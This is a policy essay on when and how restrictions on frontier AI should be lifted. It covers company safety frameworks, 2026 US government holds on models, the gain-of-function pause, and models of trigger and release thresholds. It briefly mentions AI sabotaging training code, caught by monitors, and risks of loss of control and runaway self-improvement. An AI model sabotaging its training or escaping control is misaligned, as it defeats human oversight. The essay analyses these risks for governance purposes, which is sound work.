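When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. These include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out. It wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold.

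The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed the milder ASL-2 safeguards for any model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4 in May, but it could have gone back to ASL-2 if later tests had shown it. The same standard of evidence therefore applied to tightening and loosening safeguards. The policy also required a follow-up assessment to check whether the model needed even stricter safeguards, not whether fewer would be enough.

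Anthropic never relaxed the ASL-3 protections that it first applied to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having settled whether the model needed them. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections and to keep them at least as robust over time, which makes them a permanent minimum. By then, whether Opus 4 needed them mattered little, because Anthropic had released more capable models that needed them more.

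This outcome is reasonable for biological weapons, since later models are unlikely to know less biology. Anthropic reduces the burden in a narrower way, by exempting trusted users from some of the filters. A biologist with a legitimate purpose can get an answer while the filters still cover everyone else. A control on AI research could similarly exempt safety work, as AI Futures Project proposes for its nine-month wait.

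The case also shows that a company can narrow a safeguard before it takes effect. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal a model.

### Changing the policy instead of meeting its conditions

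Companies can also escape a restriction by rewriting it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, recommendations for the industry, and the conditional delays. Anthropic removed the commitment before it had led to a pause, so the company never had to satisfy a release condition.

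Four more versions followed in less than five months, and two of them changed the definition of the AI research threshold. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which would not look like steady progress. But the change also excludes cases where AI does most of the research and makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

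Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to represent its public mission. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see what has been loosened, but they have no guaranteed time to object before it takes effect.

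Anthropic can change individual safeguards less formally. It must follow the safeguard descriptions in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, or disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but they need approval from the board and the trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

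### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet a higher standard of security. A model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI could recognise this if it had an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

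That last condition is a persistence rule on the trigger. At five times the 2024 pace, each month of waiting would allow five months' worth of progress. The other condition reduces the risk of waiting because OpenAI can act as soon as it recognises a superhuman research agent.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This release condition depends on safeguards, so the halt could end while capability continued to rise. But OpenAI would write the standard itself during the halt, when the pressure to resume would be greatest. A group of internal experts advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

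OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's restriction can also end because of a competitor, when Anthropic loses its lead, but OpenAI attached more conditions.

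The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguishes AI that has substantially accelerated AI development from AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost. The second level calls for stronger protection against theft. Before a large internal deployment of a model at either level, the company reviews a safety case, and a corporate governance body decides whether it is adequate. If the available safeguards are too weak, Google DeepMind may pause deployment or development until it can apply adequate ones. The framework has no separate test for later reducing a safeguard, and no minimum time before the company may do so.

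All three companies decide for themselves when to lift a restriction. None has to show that a measurement has stayed below a lower release threshold for a set time. Outside reviewers can criticise the decision but can't block it.

### How the US government ended its holds

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees and those in the United States. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their built-in safeguards.

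The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the hold after 18 days, writing on June 30 that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model. Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, returned to the public on July 1.

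Restoring access to selected users before everyone else resembles moving down one level of a graduated control. However, officials allowed the general release only four days after the limited one, which gave them little time to learn from it.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, citing Reuters. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release. It said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Such a scale could provide a signal for future holds, but it did not exist when this hold ended. The publicly stated grounds for lifting the hold were mostly promises about future conduct, not evidence that the models had become harder to jailbreak.

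The legal status of the hold on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less certain. In late June the administration pushed the company to restrict the model to government-approved users. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on July 7 that the administration had given its approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official denied that the government had granted permission or that OpenAI had needed it, citing President Trump's June 2 executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

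By the official's account, OpenAI had been free to release the model all along, but if the source was right, the government lifted a restriction that its own order did not allow it to impose as a licensing requirement. In either case, there was no published condition OpenAI could show it had met. Its executives said in June that the voluntary review process promised in the order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

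The process remained secret once it took shape. In August the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a framework for evaluating models, but the White House would not release it publicly (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

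### A defined process or official flexibility

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he extended the idea to training and proposed letting agencies block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security."

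This wording implies a release condition, because a company could presumably resume once its safeguards had caught up. The well-defined administrative process Amodei calls for would then require the agency to explain which improvements were missing. Without that explanation, a company might spend months fixing the wrong problem.

The June holds show why the reasons for a restriction matter. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The administration may have acted on Fable 5 only because of jailbreaks, but outsiders could not check this against a published standard. Amodei's obvious interest in limiting a power that the government has used against his company does not make his argument wrong.

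There is also a good case for leaving officials some discretion. Anthropic's experience suggests that rules written in advance can become outdated. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified beforehand because they might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. The June talks also led to a partial release to selected users within two weeks, which a rigid rule might not have allowed. In an emergency, officials may need to act before they can state exactly what would make a model safe.

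ARI proposes that an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court reviewed the case quickly, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this rule had applied to Fable 5, the government would have had to go to court by June 15 or let the order end.

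The court would make it harder to keep an order in force for political reasons, but the 72-hour default may leave too little time to gather evidence about a new model, particularly if the company has most of it. ARI would address this by keeping government examiners in regular contact with each company, so that officials already know a good deal before an emergency.

For ordinary safety standards, ARI takes the opposite approach. Regulators could relax a technical requirement if better science made it unnecessary, but they could never accept a smaller margin of safety than the one already set. For example, a regulator might drop a rule that people must review every change an AI system makes to training code if automated monitors had proved at least as good at catching sabotage. This would prevent companies from rewriting their commitments as Anthropic did, but still let a particular restriction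 end. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

An AI agency could adopt the guided discretion that bank regulators use. It would publish its tests and its conditions for lifting a restriction, leaving out sensitive details, and explain in writing any decision to depart from them.

The table compares the main release terms, including ARI's proposal.

| Rule or case | Trigger | Release condition | Minimum time | Who decides |
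|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute presumption | More than 10²⁵ training operations | None based on compute; provider may contest the status when notifying | None | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, designation by decision | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact models | Reassessment for new reasons | 6 months before a request | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users | Fewer than 45 million | 1 year, then 4 months' notice | European Commission |
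| Anthropic, AI research threshold | Research staff replaceable by AI, or progress at twice the earlier pace | None stated | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, delay while ahead | Model above that threshold and no close rival | Strong safety argument, or loss of the lead | None | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard | None | OpenAI's leadership |
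| Google DeepMind, hold | Available safeguards too weak | Adequate safeguards | None | Google DeepMind |
| US hold on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fear of jailbreaks | Agreement with the government | None; lasted 18 days | Commerce Department |
| US hold on GPT-5.6 | Government request | Further tests and meetings | None; lasted about two weeks | Disputed |
| ARI's proposed emergency order | Present or imminent severe harm | Automatic lapse unless extended | None; 72 hours at most without a court petition | Senior officials, then a court |

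## What late release and early release cost, and how wide the gap should be

A regulator choosing a release threshold has to weigh the loss from keeping a restriction too long against the loss from lifting it too soon. Suppose a regulator decides every quarter whether to restrict a company's AI research for the next three months. Society loses 3 units from delayed benefits in each quarter with the restriction. In each quarter without it, society loses 60 units if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. These figures are invented, and the example assumes the restriction prevents all the harm.

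Let p be the probability that the danger is real. An unrestricted quarter has an expected cost of 60p, which is more than 3 when p is above 5%. If switching costs nothing, the regulator should therefore impose the restriction above 5% and lift it below 5%, with no gap.

Now suppose each switch causes a loss of 2 units through interrupted experiments, audits and legal disputes. If the restriction is off, the expected loss is 60p from leaving it off and 3 + 2, or 5, from imposing it, so the regulator should impose it when p is above 5/60, or 8.3%. If the restriction is on, the expected loss is 3 from keeping it and 60p + 2 from lifting it, so the regulator should lift it when p is below 1/60, or 1.7%. Between these thresholds, for example at 4%, the regulator should leave the restriction as it is.

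The trigger threshold is (c + k)/H and the release threshold is (c − k)/H, where c is the cost of a restricted quarter, k is the cost of a switch and H is the harm. In the table, one figure changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Impose above | Release below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Switching is free | 5% | 5% |
| A switch costs 1 instead of 2 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| A restricted quarter costs 6 instead of 3 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
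| The harm is 600 instead of 60 | 0.83% | 0.17% |
| Each decision lasts a year | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Switching costs create the gap between the two thresholds, and greater potential harm lowers both. If the harm is ten times as large, both thresholds fall to a tenth of their previous values, so the trigger is still five times the release threshold. But the gap is then less than 0.7 percentage points, and assessors may be unable to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.8% one.

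If a switch cost 3 units or more, the release threshold would be zero or lower, and a regulator who looked only one quarter ahead would never lift the restriction. Over a year, lifting it would bring four quarters of savings for one switching cost. Looking only one quarter ahead can therefore cause late release even when the regulator estimates every cost correctly.

### Why small switching costs can justify a wide gap

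The quarterly example leaves out the chance that the danger will soon change again. The economist Avinash Dixit modeled a similar problem in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), in which a firm must pay to enter a market and loses that money if it leaves.

Suppose it costs the firm $4 to enter and $1 a year to operate, leaving is free, and the interest rate is 2.5%. If the firm expected today's price to last forever, it would enter when the price was above $1.10, which covers the operating cost and 10 cents of interest on the $4. It would leave when the price fell below $1. If the price instead moves randomly by about 10% a year, the firm should enter only at $1.47 and stay until the price falls to $0.77. It waits to enter so it can see whether a high price lasts, and it tolerates some losses before leaving because coming back would cost another $4.

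Even very small costs have this effect, because the gap shrinks only with the cube root of the switching cost. If entry cost 4 cents instead of $4, the gap would fall from 70 cents to about 13. A firm that expected the price to stay constant would have a gap of a tenth of a cent.

The same mathematics can be applied to the AI example. Suppose the probability of danger moves up or down at random by about three percentage points a quarter, and the regulator barely discounts the future. The best thresholds then lie at equal distances on either side of 5%. In cost units, that distance is

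h = (1.5 × k × s²)^(1/3)

where k is the cost of a switch and s is the typical quarterly change in 60p, here 1.8 units. If a switch costs 2 units, h is 2.13 units, which is 3.6 percentage points. The regulator should impose the restriction at 8.6% and lift it at 1.4%.

| Cost of a switch | Gap when looking one quarter ahead | Gap when the probability keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |
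| 0.25 | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.002 | 0.007 points | 0.7 points |

The two methods nearly agree in the first row only by coincidence. If an agency streamlined its procedures and cut the cost of a switch to an eighth, it should halve the gap, whereas the one-quarter calculation would cut the gap to an eighth. The formula is approximate because a probability can't fall below zero.

### Waiting when a mistake is permanent

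Dixit's firm can always reverse its decision by paying the cost, but an AI regulator may not be able to, because lifting a restriction could cause irreversible harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that there is an extra reason to delay an irreversible decision, such as building on wild land, if waiting brings information.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that lifting a restriction would cause a permanent loss of 1,000 units. Keeping the restriction loses 3 units a quarter, and society will have full defences in five years. Switching itself causes no loss.

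| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Lift the restriction now | 10 |
| Keep it for five years | 60 |
| Wait one quarter for a test that always detects the danger | 3.6 |
| Wait one quarter for a test that detects it half the time | 8.3 |
| Wait one quarter and learn nothing | 13 |

In the two rows with a useful test, the regulator lifts the restriction if the test finds nothing and otherwise keeps it for the remaining 19 quarters. Lifting the restriction now is much better than keeping it for five years, but waiting for a moderately good test is better than either. The test is worth waiting for only if it detects the danger at least a third of the time.

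The regulator should lift the restriction if the half-reliable test finds nothing. The chance of danger then falls to about 0.5% and the expected loss from release to 5 units. Waiting another quarter for an equally good test would lose 3 units and reduce the expected loss from release by only about 2.5.

Several assumptions behind these models fail for AI. Dixit's firm knows the exact price and is too small to influence it, whereas a regulator has only a disputed estimate of the danger, and the restriction itself can change that danger. The firm's price is as likely to fall as to rise, but AI capability mostly rises, so a low risk today may not last. The firm also pays its own costs, while in AI, companies bear much of the cost of a restriction and everyone bears the danger. Companies and the public would therefore choose different thresholds even if they agreed on the probability of harm.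 The models can show which way a consideration should move a threshold, but they cannot supply the percentages.

### The pause in funding for gain-of-function research

On October 17, 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for some gain-of-function research. The funding did not resume for more than three years. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. The White House also asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop them voluntarily.

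Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, initially stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them go ahead. The other eleven, eight on influenza and three on MERS, remained ineligible for funding until the pause ended.

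The pause had no set end date, and its end did not depend on a measurement. NIH commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. In January 2017 the White House said agencies could lift the pause once they had adopted a suitable review process. The health department published one on December 19, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

The viruses were no less dangerous than in 2014, but a panel would now review each risky proposal and ask, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question. The government released the restriction because its oversight had improved, as it might one day release a restriction on AI research because safeguards had improved. But the condition for release required only that a review process exist, without evidence that it worked.

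Researchers disagreed about how much harm the pause did. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, said it interrupted his work on adapting MERS to mice. The virus does not normally make mice ill, so he needed an adapted strain to test vaccines and drugs. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a critic of gain-of-function research, argued that such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for pandemics and had risked starting one by accident. Nobody can settle the disagreement by counting results, because the stopped experiments produced none.

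The exemptions probably prevented some of the worst harms. NIH let several of the MERS mouse studies resume within a few months, which reduced the harm of keeping the rest of the pause in place. In the quarterly example, a less harmful restriction has lower thresholds, so exempting the most valuable work makes it reasonable to keep the rest of the restriction in place for longer.

In May 2025, President Trump restricted the field again by ordering agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House replaced the existing oversight policy, which it had 120 days to do. NIH suspended dozens of projects over the summer. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy, but the suspension remained in force because the order tied it to the policy's replacement rather than to the deadline.

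### What delay could cost in medicine and growth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of late release in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

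In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. Launching it increases average life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The model only compares launching now with never launching, so it does not show that a 90% risk would be acceptable if waiting could reduce it.

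Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If work on safety makes the risk decline at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest when the launch takes place as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is a release threshold, and it does not depend on the initial risk. The faster safety improves, the lower the threshold, because waiting another year reduces the risk more.

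Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the death rate in this model is too high (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). He uses 0.75% a year, which is the number of yearly deaths divided by the world's population. A figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives the same rate. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50% at both death rates.

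| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below (2.5% death rate) | Wait (2.5% death rate) | Wait (0.75% death rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years | 12.7 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The lower rate is the better estimate for waits of a few years. Over decades it is too low, because people who are young today will grow old. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the formula with Bostrom's rate would recommend launching immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly.

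Bostrom also models a pause after the technology exists but before people deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first, and the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In another version, the decision-makers do not know the initial risk and run a test each time safety work has reduced it by a fifth. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These tests are too weak to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but using their results still gives a better outcome than deciding without them. This supports basing a release on evidence instead of a fixed date.

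Bostrom acknowledges that the models count only people alive today, and he does not derive a policy from them. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. A further year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people receive. He expects the first few years of delay to achieve that easily.

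A control on AI research would cause a much shorter delay. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period for new models would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die in that time, or 0.26% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is very unlikely, the delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.26 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is 20%, but a risk of 0.1% can't fall by that much.

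Much of medicine and the economy could also keep benefiting from AI while limits remain in place. IFP warns that slowing the frontier could delay growth and new cures. But it argues that limiting the riskiest automated research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could put the freed resources into applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. This argument is more convincing for limits on research use than for a halt to all new models, because some cures may need more capable models than today's.

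### Progress that piles up during a restriction

A restriction on training AI models doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips or finding better methods. When the restriction ended, they could use all of these at once. Bostrom fears that this backlog, or overhang, would cause explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress, and that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

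Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of the same size would be eight times as effective after a two-year restriction. If a company also had four times as many chips by then, its effective computing power could jump 32-fold. The estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, so better methods alone could multiply effectiveness by anything from 3 to 28. Progress would probably slow during a restriction, though, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

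Without the restriction, the company would have made the same 32-fold advance over the two years, and probably a larger one. The overhang removes the time to test and adapt to each intermediate step, but researchers would have had two more years to work on safety before the most capable models arrived.

The overhang is therefore a better argument for a gradual release than for an early one. Suppose the rule limited effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the methods. If the limit doubled every two months after the restriction ended, the company would need ten months to use up a 32-fold backlog, and evaluators could test models along the way. A regulator could also limit computing power for experiments during the restriction, so that fewer ideas piled up.

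A large backlog can also delay release. It increases the harm that might follow, and in the quarterly example greater harm lowers the release threshold. A regulator who had let chips and ideas accumulate for two years would have good reason to demand more evidence of safety than after six months, and the backlog would keep growing while the company gathered that evidence. This problem mainly affects halts on training. Limits on research use leave a smaller backlog because companies can keep training and releasing models.

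Better methods also help anyone who evades the restriction. Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push research into the military, where the public would know less about it. The gain-of-function pause had a simpler gap, since it applied only to federally funded research.

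As hidden projects catch up, a restriction provides less protection but is just as burdensome as before. That could justify either releasing it or extending it to smaller computing clusters. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years if it tightened its limits on computing power as methods improved.

Lifting a restriction between rival countries may be harder than imposing it. Inspectors can check that a data centre is idle without learning how a company trains its models. To approve the next step, they would have to examine a safety case that might contain the company's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith expects governments to fear that foreign members of an international inspectorate would leak these secrets. He still thinks negotiators should plan for approvals from the start, partly because countries are less likely to accept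 a regime that doesn't provide for approvals.

### Whether a restriction would ever end

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that future AI systems may fail in new ways and need new kinds of control, but that people know too little to design those controls now (quoted in Reason, 2023). This objection has some force against setting exact thresholds in advance. For example, the defaults for route flap damping on the internet stayed in use for years after engineers had found them harmful. A government could still set the release procedure in advance and review the thresholds as evidence arrives.

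Hanson has also written on his blog that attempts to pause or slow big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government closed its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months, but they never reopened. Parliament voted that summer to phase out nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 2023.

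The American pause in virus research ended, so temporary restrictions do not always become permanent, but these two cases cannot show how often they do. German voters had opposed nuclear power for decades and the country had other sources of electricity, whereas the American scientists had no substitute for the experiments and their government had never decided to abandon the field. Demand for more capable AI is probably strong enough to make companies press for a release, although public hostility to AI could grow during a long halt.

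Bostrom suggests how a restriction could continue without anyone intending it to be permanent. The decision-makers may always be people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who could wait without much harm to themselves. Each new group would find its own reasons for another delay. He considers this more likely under a single international authority than among competing companies, one of which would eventually move ahead.

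Losing investment could also make a halt hard to reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment, which would be difficult to restart once a pause had interrupted it. But if investors withdrew, companies would buy fewer chips, and the overhang would be smaller. Critics of a pause therefore cannot give full weight to both a collapse in investment and a huge stockpile of new chips. Limits on research use would hurt investment less than a halt would, because companies could still sell their newest models.

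In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little danger of never restarting, since people are unlikely to forget a technology that would benefit them so much. She also thinks overregulating AI would do very little harm compared with underregulating it. If she is right about the stakes, the quarterly example supports much lower thresholds. The example still requires a release, however, because once the danger is low enough, even the small harm from keeping the control in place outweighs it.

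Other supporters of a pause have also planned for its release. *We're Not Ready* describes an ideal worldwide pause that would end when developers could clearly make some further progress with negligible catastrophic risk, and return before they went beyond that point, which might be soon afterwards. This stepwise approach is sensible, but each cycle would repeat the disruption of stopping and restarting work. Carlsmith likewise prefers a series of approvals, each with its own safety standard, to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race.

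In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a company that pauses alone and resumes training if others do not follow. During the pause, its staff would work on alignment and products, so the company would not have to lay them off and hire again. This lowers the cost of both the pause and the switch. However, the decision to resume depends on what rivals do, not on whether the danger has fallen, and it would require acting on ambiguous evidence, which Irving concedes companies seldom do.

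Repeated pauses could also erode political support. *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes a common worry that the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, and will turn against safety measures if no danger appears. The essay questions this reasoning. If the worry is justified, imposing a restriction does more harm, so the trigger threshold should be higher. But the worry is no reason to prolong a restriction already in force, since a late release would also use up public patience.

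### Expiry dates, reviews and the burden of proof

An expiry date, a scheduled review and a burden of proof on those who want to keep a restriction could all prevent a late release, but they fail in different ways. An expiry date matters most when the authority does nothing. Suppose an agency misses one deadline in ten because of disputes or staff shortages. In the quarterly example, if the danger is real, losses are 57 units higher in a quarter without the restriction than in a quarter with it. If the danger is not real, the restriction wastes 3 units.

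| Probability of danger | Average loss if a missed deadline ends the restriction | Average loss if it extends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The better default changes at 5%, the same break-even point as before. A rule could therefore keep a restriction in place after a missed deadline if the last assessment put the danger above 5%, and let it expire otherwise. A company should not benefit from causing a delay, so the rule would also have to extend the deadline if the company withheld evidence.

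A restriction can also expire before the evidence arrives. A one-year limit would have ended the gain-of-function pause in October 2015, before the government had the risk assessment it was waiting for. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses for a different reason, to stop an international authority from entrenching its own power. For that purpose, the authority's legal powers can expire after a long period, while each restriction expires after a shorter one that matches the time evaluators need for their tests.

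Scheduled reviews prevent accidental release because the restriction continues until somebody decides to end it, but officials can postpone them. The 120-day deadline of 2025 put no pressure on the White House because missing it had no consequences for the officials responsible. Missing a review needs to have a consequence, such as a duty to publish the latest assessment or a company's right to take the question to court. Otherwise, a restriction can stay in place for years, as the yellow level on the US terrorism scale did.

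A burden of proof sets both who must provide the evidence and how strong it must be, and people often confuse the two. In the quarterly example, the agency should have to show only that the probability of danger is above the release threshold of 1.7%. If it had to show that the danger was more likely real than not, it would have to lift the restriction at a probability of 40%, even though an unrestricted quarter would then have an expected loss of 24 units, compared with 3 for a restricted one.

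Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The same danger applies when a restriction comes up for renewal, especially if it has prevented the incidents that would have been evidence for keeping it.

Demanding near-certainty from the company is the opposite mistake. Carlsmith criticises proposals that would lift a restriction only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, because other dangers continue during the wait. This standard sets the release threshold close to zero risk, and a company might never meet it however much its safeguards improved.

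Since a restricted AI company holds most of the evidence, it would have to hand over its logs and let evaluators test its models before the agency could bear the burden of proof. The agency could then reasonably have, say, 30 days to show that the risk was still above the release threshold and to state what further evidence would change its mind.
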